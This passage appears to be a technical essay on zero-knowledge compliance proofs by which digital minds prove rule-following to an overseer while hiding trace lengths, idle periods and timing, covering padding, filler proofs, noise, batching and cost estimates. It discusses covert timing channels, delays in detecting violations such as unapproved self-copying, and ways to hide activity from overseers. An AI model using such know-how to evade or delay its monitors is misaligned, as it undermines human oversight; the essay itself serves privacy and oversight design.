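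A third scheme also used two delays, but the researchers chose them assuming an attacker would not know the program's public input. An attacker who did know it could compare running times across many inputs and again tell most of the secrets apart. An overseer that sends a mind official letters likewise knows part of its input, so delays should not depend on what the mind has read.

Deliberate leaks are another reason to prefer a firm limit. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that timing can in principle carry an unlimited amount of information, and that an adversary who can influence timing can use it to send messages. For example, malicious software inside a mind could encode a memory by wasting computation in chosen intervals. It could send at most 3.3 bits per interval if there were ten visible lengths, and none if there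 were one length and a fixed schedule.

### Filler proofs for idle periods

A mind that sends proofs only while it runs reveals when it is switched off. This leaks at most one bit per interval, or 144 bits a day with ten-minute intervals. If the mind runs a quarter of the time and its idle intervals are scattered at random, the entropy is 117 bits a day. Filler proofs hide the schedule by making the mind send something in every interval.

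The overseer must not be able to tell a filler proof from a real one. Both need the same program identifiers, predicates, length, proof size and delivery time, and the prover must not skip zeros. They must also look alike after delivery. Sabzi and colleagues dealt with this problem in NetShaper, their traffic-shaping system. The internet protocol they used had built-in padding, but the receiving computer does not acknowledge it, so an observer could have recognised it by the missing reply. They sent their dummy data as ordinary data instead. If the overseer acknowledges compliance proofs, asks for lost ones again or picks some for a second check, it must do the same with fillers, and the responses must look the same.

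The extra proving work depends on the length of the fillers. The table compares total proving work with that of a mind that proves only the intervals in which it runs, without padding.

| Share of time running | Powers of two, shortest filler | Powers of two, filler lengths drawn like real ones | One fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| 25% | 1.43 | 5.5 | 27.8 |
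| One hour a day | 1.70 | 33 | 167 |

The shortest filler, with $2^{31}$ steps, takes only 1.4% of the work of an average interval. It makes an idle interval look like one in which the mind barely thought. But only a tenth of real traces are that short, so eight in a row would happen by chance about once in 100 million tries, and the overseer would easily notice a night's sleep. To hide sleep, the fillers must have the same mixture of lengths as real proofs, or every proof must have one fixed length. A mind that runs for an hour a day would then do 33 or 167 times as much proving work.

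Sending fillers only some of the time would reduce the overhead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for household devices. Sending data at a constant rate either delays real messages or wastes bandwidth, while sending dummy traffic at random times uses much less bandwidth but still leaks some information. Suppose a mind runs a quarter of the time and sends a filler in half of its idle intervals. If a proof arrives, there is a 40% chance that the mind was running, and if none arrives, the overseer knows it was idle. The overseer can also recover the mind's daily rhythm by counting the proofs that arrive at each hour over many days. Proofs arrive on about half of all days at an hour when the mind never runs, and every day at an hour when it always runs.

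A mind that is switched off cannot make its own filler proofs, so it would need software that keeps running without it to make them. It could also make them in advance, since an empty computation does not depend on what happens later. But a mind with a store of fillers could send one while it was thinking. The overseer would need evidence from outside the proof, such as a meter built into the hardware, to know that the mind had been idle.

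### Adding noise

A mind could add enough random padding to make different computations hard to distinguish, rather than making them all look identical. The random delays described above did this, but without guaranteeing how much they hid. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much an observer can learn, but that limit weakens as privacy losses add up over a long record.

NetShaper adds its noise to the amount of data waiting in a queue, so when the noise is negative, some real data has to wait longer. Sabzi and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to

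$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in the queue that the noise has to hide, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the privacy loss and the chance of failure for one measurement.

In the researchers' tests, small web files took an average of 30 milliseconds to arrive when the system sent data every 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds when it did so every 100 milliseconds. Five-second pieces of video always arrived in time to play. The dummy data used about a thousandth as much bandwidth as constant-rate padding, but they had set the constant rate high enough for 1,000 users at their busiest.

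Providing a meaningful privacy guarantee took far more noise than defeating an attack. Without protection, the researchers' best classifier could tell 40 videos apart with more than 99% accuracy. It stopped working well even when the noise allowed a privacy loss of 1,000, but a loss that large lets the odds change by a factor of $e^{1000}$, which guarantees nothing. Hiding differences of 2.5 megabytes over four measurements took noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes to limit the total privacy loss to 1, but less than 0.3 megabytes to limit it to 200. The smaller amount of noise adds less overhead, but an overseer that keeps its files can try a better classifier later.

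*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) describes a defence for household devices that offers no such guarantee but used only 10% to 14% more bandwidth at its strongest setting. Attackers that had trained only on undefended traffic still identified devices with average scores of 0.52 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. An overseer, by contrast, would know which defence a mind used and could train on defended records.

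For the example mind, NetShaper's method would add noise to the number of steps waiting to be proved. The largest difference between two intervals is about $2^{40}$ steps. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the standard deviation of the noise would be 5.3 times the longest trace, or 37 times the average. Padding every trace to $2^{40}$ steps would take less computation and leak nothing about length. Adding noise is worthwhile when many minds share a prover, because the amount needed does not grow with the number of minds. Shared among 100 minds, it would be about 37% of each mind's average work.

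Noise also adds much less overhead when the mind reports only a total. Smart meters created a similar problem for electricity companies because they record when people use power at home. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010), the meter signs its readings and gives them to the customer, who computes the bill and proves in zero knowledge that it is correct, so the company never sees the readings. But Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial (2011) point out in *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* that the correct bill can still leak them. Someone who knows that a customer used power in only one hour can divide the bill by that hour's price to get the exact amount used. The customer can prevent this by paying more than they owe.

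The main example resembles the case of a digital mind. An intelligence agency rents 10,000 processors at $0.12 an hour each and fears that its bills will reveal which days it computed heavily. Paying for full use all year would hide everything but cost $10,512,000. The agency can instead add to each bill a random amount that averages $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that the hidden period could cost. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one bill a year, hiding any single hour costs an average of $12,000, any day $288,000 and any week about $2 million. With monthly bills, these costs are 12 times as high, because each bill needs its own random amount.

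The same formula applies if the example mind pays for its proofs by the step. To hide one ten-minute interval at $\varepsilon=0.1$, it must overpay by an average of ten times the cost of its longest trace, which is the cost of 69 average intervals. That adds 0.13% to a yearly bill, 1.6% to monthly bills and 48% to daily ones. Hiding a whole day in a yearly bill adds 19%. A designer should therefore issue bills and other totals as rarely as possible.

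Danezis and colleagues add only positive amounts to the bill, so that it always covers the cost. This makes the protection one-sided, because a very low bill can still prove that the customer used little. They assume that low use is less sensitive than high use, which may not be true for a mind that wants to hide how long it was switched off.

The customer can get most of the extra money back. It keeps a secret balance of what it has overpaid and publishes a commitment to that balance. With each payment, it proves in zero knowledge that the balance is not negative. In a later month it can then pay less than it owes, and the company cannot tell whether the customer is adding to the balance or drawing it down. This works because the company still has the overpaid money, whereas the computation used to prove empty steps cannot be recovered. A mind could therefore use rebates to hide its spending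 from a proving company, but not to reduce the computation that padding requires.

### Padding chosen by looking at the secret

Like any other public parameter, the amount of padding leaks information if the mind chooses it after seeing what it has to hide. A mind that used Padmé on ordinary days and a fixed length on sensitive ones would show the overseer which days were sensitive. Likewise, the choice of $2^{37}$ for the example mind is safe only if it is based on public information about minds in general.

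NetShaper has a mild form of this problem. It caps how much data it sends at once, and the cap depends on how many connections are active, so an observer can learn that number. Sabzi and colleagues could hide the number by fixing the cap at a level suitable for 1,000 connections, but this significantly increased the overhead when few were active.

### When a busy mind exceeds the limit

*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) notes that a program that always takes the same time must either cut its input short or reveal an upper limit on the input's size. A time limit can also be hard to set. Sabzi and colleagues based theirs on the longest times they measured, and warn that an ordinary desktop computer may occasionally take longer, which would break the guarantee.

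If the example mind pads every trace to $2^{39}$ steps instead of $2^{40}$, and sends a second proof when that is not enough, its proving work falls from 6.9 to 3.8 times the average. But 10% of intervals then need a second proof, which leaks about 68 bits a day and shows the overseer when the mind was busiest. A higher limit makes second proofs rarer, but each one reveals more. If only one interval in ten years exceeds the limit, its second proof identifies it among 525,600 intervals.

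A better solution is to let unfinished work wait. The mind could prove exactly $2^{38}$ steps every ten minutes, taking them from a queue and adding empty steps when the queue runs out. Each proof would cover the next $2^{38}$ steps without revealing which interval they came from, so the predicates would have to be checkable in pieces. This takes 1.73 times the average work and leaks nothing about length unless the queue gets too long. If intervals are independent, the average wait is about ten minutes, and a wait of more than about three hours should happen at most once in ten years.

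Real intervals would not be independent. An hour of thinking at full capacity would put the queue three hours behind, and a difficult week could put it days behind. Either the overseer would have to accept longer delays or the mind would need a higher fixed rate. Collecting a day's work into one fixed-size batch is a version of the same idea.

The queue still needs a maximum length, and the designer has to decide in advance what happens when it is full. NetShaper throws away data that has waited too long, and its guarantee depends on this. A mind can't throw away proofs without appearing to break the rules. It could send the proofs late, which the overseer would see, or slow down until the queue shrinks, which protects privacy by restricting thought. Wei and colleagues describe a similar compromise in Fuzz, a database system that cuts off long computations. Fuzz loses some accuracy and can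 still take 2.5 to 6 times as long as an unprotected system.

### Who pays for the padding

If each mind pays for its own proofs, the price of padding will affect how it thinks. Rounding up to powers of two makes the price jump suddenly. A mind that has used exactly $2^{39}$ steps in an interval would double its proving bill by taking one more, so it would have a reason to stop there, even in the middle of a difficult decision. The overseer would then see unusually few traces in the next size up.

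With one fixed length, every interval costs the same, so a mind saves nothing by thinking less. If fillers are compulsory, it saves nothing by staying switched off either. This is hardest on minds that run very little, some of which may be unable to afford more. A mind that runs for an hour a day would pay as much as one that thinks at full capacity all day.

With rebates, every mind could pay the maximum each month and later reclaim what it had not used, without the proving company learning the amount. Minds that thought little would pay little in the end, but every mind would again save money by thinking less. The poorest might also struggle to pay the maximum up front.

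Optional padding would be worse for privacy, because the overseer could ask why a mind had paid for more of it than its neighbours. Padding should therefore be compulsory and the same for everyone, which is a good reason for the overseer or the public to pay for it. The payment would have to be a flat sum per mind, since claims based on actual work would reveal trace lengths again. An overseer that paid would also have a reason to drop predicates it did not need, but it might try to save money by weakening the padding too, so the law that creates the regime should set the level of padding.

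## Batching proofs, and what it costs

Padding every interval to the maximum length multiplies the example mind's proving work by 6.9, because most intervals are much shorter than the longest. The total work per day varies far less, so padding one daily proof takes only about 1.5 times the average work. With daily proofs, however, the overseer may learn of a violation a day late.

This is batching over time, in which one proof covers many intervals. A mind can also batch over predicates, with one proof that it obeyed all ten rules, and several minds can batch together, with one proof that they all complied. Batching over predicates is the easiest to justify, because the example mind would otherwise send 1,440 proofs a day, and if just one went missing, the overseer would know which rule to ask about.

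### Turning many proofs into one

The example mind can make a daily proof with the same kind of recursion that combines the segments of a single trace:

1. Split each interval's trace into segments and prove each segment.
2. Run a merging program on two proofs. It checks both and produces one proof that both were valid, with the original two as part of its witness.
3. Repeat with the merged proofs until only one remains.
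4. Wrap that proof in a Groth16 proof and send it.

RISC Zero's software also lets users merge the finished proofs of several programs. An average interval of the example mind has about 151,000 segments of $2^{20}$ steps, so proving a day's 144 intervals already takes about 22 million merges. Merging the 144 interval proofs into one adds only 143 more, and the final proof is still 256 bytes.

The merging program should also check that each interval starts in the state where the previous one ended, or the mind could leave an interval out. The mind should still publish commitments on a fixed ten-minute schedule, which stops it from replacing an incriminating trace before the daily proof is due. The commitments are all the same size, so they reveal nothing about trace length.

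Checking a proof inside another proof takes a lot of computation. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a cheaper method called folding, which merges the computations before anyone proves them. Suppose two computations must satisfy $a_1b_1=c_1$ and $a_2b_2=c_2$. The prover adds them together with a random weight $v$:

$$(a_1+va_2)(b_1+vb_2) = c_1 + v(a_1b_2+a_2b_1) + v^2c_2.$$

The prover must commit to all the values, including the middle term, before learning $v$, so that if either original equation is false, the combined one will almost certainly fail. The prover can keep folding in new computations and make one short proof at the end.

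Aggregation schemes take finished proofs and compress them without recursion. Gailly, Maller and Nitulescu, in *SnarkPack*, do this for Groth16. Each Groth16 proof consists of three values, $A$, $B$ and $C$. To check it, the overseer calculates a value $Y$ from the statement and tests whether $e(A,B)=Y\cdot e(C,D)$, where $e$ is a function called a pairing and $D$ is a public constant. SnarkPack raises each proof's equation to a different power of a random number $r$ and multiplies them all together:

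$$\prod_i e(A_i,B_i)^{r^i} = \prod_i Y_i^{r^i}\cdot e\Big(\prod_i C_i^{r^i},\,D\Big).$$

One false equation would almost certainly make the product false. The aggregator also has to prove that it calculated these products from the original proofs. It does so by repeatedly folding the list of proofs to half its length, which takes 13 rounds for 8,192 proofs.

On a 32-core machine, SnarkPack combined 8,192 proofs in 8.7 seconds. The result was 40 kB, compared with about 1.6 MB for the separate proofs, and took 163 milliseconds to check. SnarkPack saves space only above roughly 150 proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports a smaller test with a different proof system. Sixteen combined proofs were 11.6 times smaller than sixteen separate ones and about 2.1 times faster to check, but proving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of proofs.

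### What the combined proof and the aggregator reveal

SnarkPack reduces the overseer's storage and checking time but does little for the mind's privacy. The overseer still needs the public inputs of every original proof, so it would know how many proofs there were and what each was about. A recursive proof can hide these details by making the original statements part of its witness, so its own statement can be as simple as "this mind obeyed all ten rules today".

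An overseer could also estimate how many items some batches contain from the size of the proof. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) used RISC Zero to prove business processes of up to 30 activities. Checking time rose in proportion to proof size, from 0.04 seconds for a small proof of one activity to 0.73 seconds for a composite proof of 30.

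Whoever combines the proofs sees all the details that the final proof hides. SnarkPack's aggregator receives every proof and every statement, and could also record when each arrived. A mind that batches over time or predicates should therefore combine its own proofs on hardware that the overseer does not control.

### The price of hourly and daily batches

The longest interval has $M=2^{40}$ steps and the shortest has $a=2^{30}$. The mean is $M/6.94\approx0.144M$, and because lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean of the squares is

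$$\frac{M^2-a^2}{2\ln(M/a)} \approx 0.0721M^2.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{0.0721-0.144^2}\,M \approx 0.227M$, or 1.57 times the mean. If $n$ intervals are independent, the mean of their total grows in proportion to $n$, but its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Padding the total to four standard deviations above its mean multiplies the average work by

$$1+\frac{4\times1.57}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 1+\frac{6.29}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

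| Batch | Intervals | Proving work compared with the average | How often a batch exceeds its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, padded to the maximum | 1 | 6.9 | Never |
| One hour | 6 | 3.6 | About every six weeks |
| One day | 144 | 1.5 | About every 24 years |
| One week | 1,008 | 1.2 | Less than once in 300 years |

The last column accounts for very long totals, which are more common than a normal distribution would predict, especially in small batches. To exceed its limit as rarely as the daily batch does, the hourly batch would need a limit of about 4.9 times its average work. When a batch is too long, the mind can carry the extra steps over to the next one, so the overseer won't necessarily notice.

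A daily batch of one fixed size leaks nothing about trace length, while separate proofs rounded to powers of two leak up to 478 bits a day. A limit of $2^{45}$ steps would suit a prover that needs a power of two, and takes 1.54 times the average computation. Daily batches also reduce the number of machines the mind needs, because it no longer has to prove its longest trace in ten minutes.

Real intervals are unlikely to be independent. If every pair of intervals in a day has correlation $\rho$, the multiplier becomes

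$$1+6.29\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

A correlation of 0.1 raises the work for a daily batch from 1.5 to 3.0 times the average. If the correlation is instead 0.9 between neighbouring intervals and fades with time, the work is about 3.2 times the average. If all intervals in a day have the same length, batching saves nothing and the work is again 6.9 times the average. The designer should therefore measure how busy periods cluster across minds in general before choosing a daily limit.

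### Proving compliance after the fact

With a daily batch, a violation goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 at most, plus the time to finish the proof. The mind can shorten that proving time by proving each interval as soon as it ends. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the same approach in systems that batch blockchain transactions. If those systems prove the blocks in parallel, the delay depends on the slowest block and the time for recursion.

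The working systems closest to a compliance regime face the same choice between checking immediately and checking later. A middlebox is a device that inspects network traffic, for example to block adult websites in a school, but it can't read encrypted traffic. In *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues had the user's computer prove that each encrypted message followed the network's rules. The middlebox forwarded the message only if the proof was valid.

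In Grubbs and colleagues' system, generating a proof took about 14 seconds when a user opened a connection and 3 to 8 seconds for each later message that needed one. The middlebox checked each proof in only 2 to 5 milliseconds, but even that could be too slow for a busy network. They suggest that the middlebox could forward traffic immediately, check the proofs later, perhaps in batches, and block anyone whose proof failed. They also note that their proofs don't prevent leaks through timing or metadata in the underlying traffic.

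In *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues built a faster version and tested it on requests to look up a website's address, which normally take about 20 milliseconds.

| Mode | Delay added to each request |
|---|---|
| Prove and check before forwarding | About 400 ms |
| Prepare part of the proof while the computer is idle | About 250 ms |
| Forward first and check later | None |

In the last mode, the middlebox forwards the message and starts a timer. If the timer runs out before a valid proof arrives, the middlebox can block the user. Zombie can also check proofs in batches, which takes 121 milliseconds per batch plus 38 milliseconds per proof on one processor thread. With 64 messages per batch, the middlebox handled 380 messages a second, almost five times as many as without batching.

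Zombie lets users choose the batch size according to how busy they are, and a batch proof is as large as the separate proofs put together. Both features would be mistakes in a compliance scheme, because an overseer could tell how busy a mind was from either the number of items or the size of the proof. Batching in Zombie saves the middlebox work. In a compliance scheme, it would also have to hide the mind's level of activity from the overseer.

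### Which rules can wait

Zhang and colleagues argue that late checks are good enough for many network rules. Someone who looks up a blocked website may get its address, but the middlebox can still stop them from browsing it. If someone uploads confidential files, the middlebox may be able to stop the transfer before too much has left. In both cases the harm builds up gradually, so the middlebox can still limit it after the first violation.

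Rules for minds differ in the same way:

| Rule | Can the proof wait a day? |
|---|---|
| Stay within a yearly computing budget | Yes. The overseer can deduct any excess from the rest of the year. |
| Do not discriminate when deciding loans | Usually. A bank can review a decision before paying out. |
| Do not disclose confidential data | Only if a day's worth of disclosures would be tolerable. |
| Do not torture simulated beings | No. Nobody can undo the suffering, and a fast simulation could fit years of it into a day. |
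| Do not copy yourself to an unapproved machine | No. The copy could be out of reach by midnight. |

Even ten-minute proofs would come too late for the last rule. The overseer would need to hold back the mind's outgoing data until it had a valid proof, as Zombie does in its slower modes. Holding back data would not prevent torture, which can happen entirely inside the mind, so there the overseer could only shorten the delay.

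A mind could prove its urgent predicates every ten minutes and the rest once a day. If all ten predicates take the same work to prove and one is urgent, the total is $0.1\times6.9+0.9\times1.5\approx2.1$ times the average work. With two urgent predicates, the total is 2.6 times the average. The overseer would have to justify every predicate it called urgent, since each one adds about half the mind's average proving work.

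### Sharing a batch with other minds

Many minds could share a batch to avoid the delay. If their busy periods are independent, the trace lengths of 144 minds over the same ten minutes average out as well as one mind's 144 intervals. The group could then send a proof every ten minutes with about 1.5 times the average work. It would save less if most of the minds worked the same hours. The group would also need someone to act as aggregator and combine the proofs, and the aggregator could learn how much each mind had computed.

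*ZK-AMS* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a group might limit what its aggregator learns. The system lets people join an online platform by proving that they hold a credential issued to a real, unique person. The users encrypt their witnesses and fold them together while still encrypted. They then all help decrypt the folded result, which the aggregator turns into one proof.

The protection fails if the aggregator conspires with all but one of the users, because they can subtract their own contributions from the result to isolate the remaining user's. A single user can also stall the batch by refusing to help with decryption. Encrypted folding is also slow, taking 86 seconds for 16 users and 1,616 seconds for 128. Including the other steps, a batch of 32 took under seven minutes and a batch of 64 took 13, so only the smaller would fit in a ten-minute interval. These users were proving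 facts about a credential, which is a tiny computation compared with a mind's.

The minds could instead hide who sent each proof. *Zecale* (2020), a design for combining proofs on Ethereum, suggests sending them to the aggregator through an anonymity network, which makes it hard to link a message to its sender but adds delay.

Some such trade-off is unavoidable. *Anonymity Trilemma* summarises a proof that no communication system can combine strong anonymity, little extra traffic and little delay if someone is watching the whole network. Strong anonymity here means the observer has only a negligible chance of identifying the sender.

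Suppose a million minds each send one proof a day at a random time. If the network delivers every proof within a minute, an observer knows the sender is one of the roughly 700 minds that sent a proof in the last minute. If the network holds all proofs until midnight, any of the million could have sent each one, but some proofs arrive a day late. If every mind sends a message every minute and nearly all are dummies, the anonymity is just as good and the delay is only a minute, but the network carries 1,440 times as much traffic.

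*Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) concludes that users cannot escape this trade-off just by working together.

When every mind must file on a schedule, the minds already send the extra messages, and at 256 bytes per proof the traffic is negligible. Making the dummies takes more work. Meaningless encrypted data would fool someone watching only the network, but fooling the aggregator would require valid filler proofs, each with its own proving work.

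### Finding the violator in a failed batch

If one mind in a shared batch breaks a rule, the aggregator cannot make a valid proof that everyone complied, and the failure alone does not show which mind was responsible. The aggregator can find a single violator by splitting the batch in half, testing each half, and repeating the process with the half that fails. This takes ten rounds for a batch of 1,024 minds.

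The search takes longer when more entries are invalid. *Achieving Data Truthfulness and Privacy Preservation in Data Markets* (2018) tested a similar search on batches of 1,024 digital signatures and found that batching was faster than checking each signature separately as long as fewer than about 16% were invalid. *Zecale* warns that an attacker could exploit the search to severely slow the system by submitting just enough bad proofs to spoil every batch.

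An overseer could use the same trick to break the privacy of a shared batch. If it controlled just one mind in the group, it could have that mind submit bad proofs, forcing the aggregator to keep testing smaller and smaller subgroups. To prevent this, the tests should use proofs of the same fixed size as before, and the overseer should receive only the name of the violator.

A recursive proof can avoid the search by including a public list of which minds passed. The overseer then learns only whether each mind passed, which it is entitled to know, and not the length of any mind's trace. But a dishonest aggregator could discard a mind's valid proof and report that none had arrived. The aggregator should therefore have to give each mind a signed receipt, and a mind that doesn't get one should be able to file directly with the overseer.

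Technical faults make such a list necessary for large groups. If faults disrupt one interval in 1,000 for each mind, a group of 1,000 minds has a 37% chance of completing a ten-minute interval without a fault. A mind that files its own daily batch can usually repair a fault and try again before midnight. But a missing daily proof is then stronger evidence of a violation, because a fault is less likely to explain it.

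Groups also give less protection when their membership changes. Suppose a million minds form groups of 1,000, and one mind has a harmless habit that makes its group's proof late every day. After the first late proof, that mind is still hidden among 999 others. If the groups are reshuffled at random overnight, only about one of those 999 will be in the late group again the next day. Intersection attacks on anonymous senders work the same way, but more slowly.

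Keeping groups fixed slows the narrowing of suspects but does not stop it, because a mind is no longer a suspect if it leaves a group and the group's proofs are still late. If 1% of the remaining original members leave each month, about 300 of the 1,000 are still suspects after ten years. A designer should change groups as rarely as possible and schedule every group's proof late enough that no member's habits can delay it.

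## A worked design for one mind, with its costs and tests

The privacy measures described so far all multiply the work of proving, so the computation they add depends on how much an ordinary proof takes. Doubling the work might be practical if an ordinary proof takes little computation, but if it takes a lot, doubling it might require the output of a power station.

### The base price of a proof

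Zero-knowledge virtual machines such as SP1 and RISC Zero can prove almost any program, but Cui and colleagues say that proving can be hundreds of thousands to millions of times slower than running the program directly. They estimate that their chip for generating traces, combined with existing accelerators, could make the whole process up to 963 times faster. Proving could then still be hundreds or thousands of times slower than running the program.

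The factor also depends on the kind of work. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) measured a program that searches for good investment portfolios. Evaluating the portfolios took 17% of the ordinary running time but 74% of the virtual machine's cycles, because the machine has to emulate floating-point arithmetic. Hashing took 40% of the time but 0.4% of the cycles. A second of evaluation therefore produced nearly 500 times as many cycles as a second of hashing. A designer should measure the base price on a realistic mixture of a mind's activities, since a single benchmark could be wrong by a large factor.

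Provers built for neural networks are much faster, which helps if the mind is a neural network. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a language model's computation layer by layer. One part of a layer takes 6.3 seconds to prove, about 26 times as long as computing it. These figures exclude setup and the layer's attention part, which takes longer to prove as the model gets wider, so 26 is too low for a whole model.

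A better starting point is FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model wrote a reply while hiding the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, for a model with 400 billion parameters, proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

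The proofs in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) are not zero-knowledge, yet they take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The two systems use different models and hardware, but their similar slowdowns suggest that most of the extra time comes from proving the computation and only a little from hiding it.

Proofs about a mind might take more computation than either, because it would presumably learn from experience. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model, takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself.

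Suppose the example mind's thinking keeps one H100, a common data-centre GPU, running all day. At 700 watts, that GPU uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. At the factor of 72, proving the mind's compliance would take 72 more GPUs and about 1,200 kWh a day, roughly as much as 40 American homes use. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the computer.

The estimate optimistically assumes that one pass over the trace can serve all the predicates, although FlashProve proves only a single fact about a model's output. If each predicate needed its own proof of the whole trace, the example mind's average of 7.15 proofs per interval would raise the base requirement to 515 GPUs. Nobody has yet written a predicate that can recognise suffering in a trace, so nobody knows how much computation checking one would take.

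The mind might also have to change how it thinks. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integers, and the proof applies to the integer version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of one model had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company might accept that as a small loss of accuracy, but a mind might not want to become a slightly different mind to be provable.

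*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged and checks a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, however, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every reply without getting caught, so the proof would be useless against torture that took up a tenth of a mind's thinking. Lowering the undetectable share to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

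These figures will probably fall. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have been closing the gap between proving and running a model over the last two years. A lower base figure would reduce every total below in proportion, leaving the ratios between designs unchanged.

### Listing and limiting what the overseer sees

With a base price in hand, a designer can work through five steps:

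1. List everything the overseer receives or could observe, including errors, delays and software updates.
2. Set a limit in bits for each item over the longest record the overseer could keep.
3. Choose padding and batching that meet those limits.
4. Multiply the extra work by the base price. If the total is too high, change the limits for every mind, not just for the one that complains.
5. Test the result, and return to the list if a test finds more than the limits allow.

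Song's paper contains a good model for the list. Song's list includes everything that the security proof allows an observer to see, such as upper limits on size, the published rules for refusing a request and a public log of outages. Proof size, arrival time, queueing and failure must not depend on anything secret. The paper leaves a running count of all requests off the list because anyone who received two numbers from that count could work out how many requests the provider had handled in between. A compliance scheme that numbered its proofs in one shared sequence would have the same leak.

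The length of the record largely decides the limits. Anything that can take two values in every interval can leak 525,600 bits in ten years, so an item that varies from one interval to the next needs a limit of zero. The designer can then allow a few bits for rare events that no design can rule out. For the example mind with a daily batch, the result might look like this:

| What the overseer sees | Bound without protection | Limit over ten years | How to meet the limit |
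|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 3.3 bits per interval | 0 | One fixed size |
| Occasional predicates | 3 bits per interval | 0 | Prove all ten every time |
| Second of arrival | 9.2 bits per interval | 0 | One fixed delivery time |
| Idle periods | 1 bit per interval | 0 | Empty steps or filler proofs |
| Missing proofs | 10 bits per interval | 97 bits | Send everything or nothing, with at most ten failures |
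| Extra questions | No bound | 158 bits | Ten questions a year |
| Software updates | Depends on who chooses the date | 0 | One public date for all minds |

The 97 bits come from counting the ways up to ten of 3,650 daily deliveries could go missing. With a delivery every ten minutes, ten failures could fall in many more places and leak 168 bits. The designer can reduce the leak with Song's idea of public outages. If a fault suspends deliveries from a whole group of minds and the operator announces it, an observer learns little about any one of them from a missing proof.

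The limits add up to 255 bits over ten years, compared with 3.3 million bits for sizes and triggers alone in the unprotected scheme. More than half of the 255 bits come from questions that the overseer chooses, so those questions are the first place to look for further reductions.

### Three designs compared

The table compares three ways for the example mind to prove its compliance. All three deliver proofs at fixed times, and the bounds assume that no proof goes missing.

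| | No padding | Fixed size every ten minutes | Fixed-size daily batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates proven | Seven, plus any triggered | All ten | All ten |
| Leakage bound per day | 910 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Proving work | 1.0 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| GPUs busy on average | 72 | 700 | 153 |
| Energy per day | 1,200 kWh | 11,700 kWh | 2,600 kWh |
| Longest wait before proving starts | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 hours |

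The overseer also has to wait for the proof. *Maverick* (2026) notes that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, so even a well-equipped mind could not report a violation instantly.

Each figure for work is the factor for padding the length (6.9 or 1.5) multiplied by the factor for proving all ten predicates (1.4). This is correct only if the work of checking a predicate is proportional to the trace length and triggers are no more common in long intervals than in short ones. If the triggers all occurred in the longest 5% of intervals, the unpadded mind would already do more work, and the products would fall from 9.7 to 8.8 and from 2.1 to 1.9.

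Busy periods that cluster matter much more. A correlation of 0.1 between the intervals in a day raises the figure for the daily batch from 2.1 to 4.3.

The mind's average workload is also a poor guide to how many GPUs it needs. Without padding, it would still need about 500 to prove its longest traces within ten minutes, and most of them would be idle most of the time. Producing fixed-size proofs every ten minutes would take 700 GPUs and keep them all busy.

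A mind that owned its proving hardware could skip the padding by sending a Groth16 proof whose statement omits the length. Proving all ten predicates would then take only 1.4 times the unpadded work, or about 101 GPUs. But anyone who could read the building's electricity meter might still see when the mind was busy, so the meter readings would also have to be kept private.

For most rules, including fair lending and yearly limits on computation, the daily batch is the best choice. Fixed-size proofs every ten minutes suit urgent rules such as a ban on torture. A ban on unapproved copying also requires someone to hold back outgoing data. The unpadded design is suitable only when the overseer is already entitled to know the workload and the triggers, for example when a company proves facts about a product whose usage it publishes.

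Proving one urgent predicate every ten minutes and the other nine once a day would take 2.9 times the unpadded work, or about 208 GPUs. That seems a reasonable amount of computation for finding out about torture within minutes.

### A game for finding leaks

A zero in the table is a claim about a design, and the software may not match it. One way to check is to play a game like the one in the definition of zero knowledge, but with the sizes and times included:

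1. Choose two activities that should look the same from outside, such as resting and working at full capacity.
2. Toss a coin to pick one, run it through the whole scheme and save everything the overseer would receive.
3. Give the record to a classifier that has trained on labelled records of both activities, and have it guess which one it was.
4. Repeat many times and compare its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

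The testers should first play the same game on the unpadded scheme. If the classifier cannot win there either, it is too weak for its failure against the padded scheme to be evidence that the padding works. They should report the result for the pair of activities that is easiest to tell apart, as well as the average. Recorded or artificial traces would do for most trials, so nobody would have to put a mind through something unpleasant for a test.

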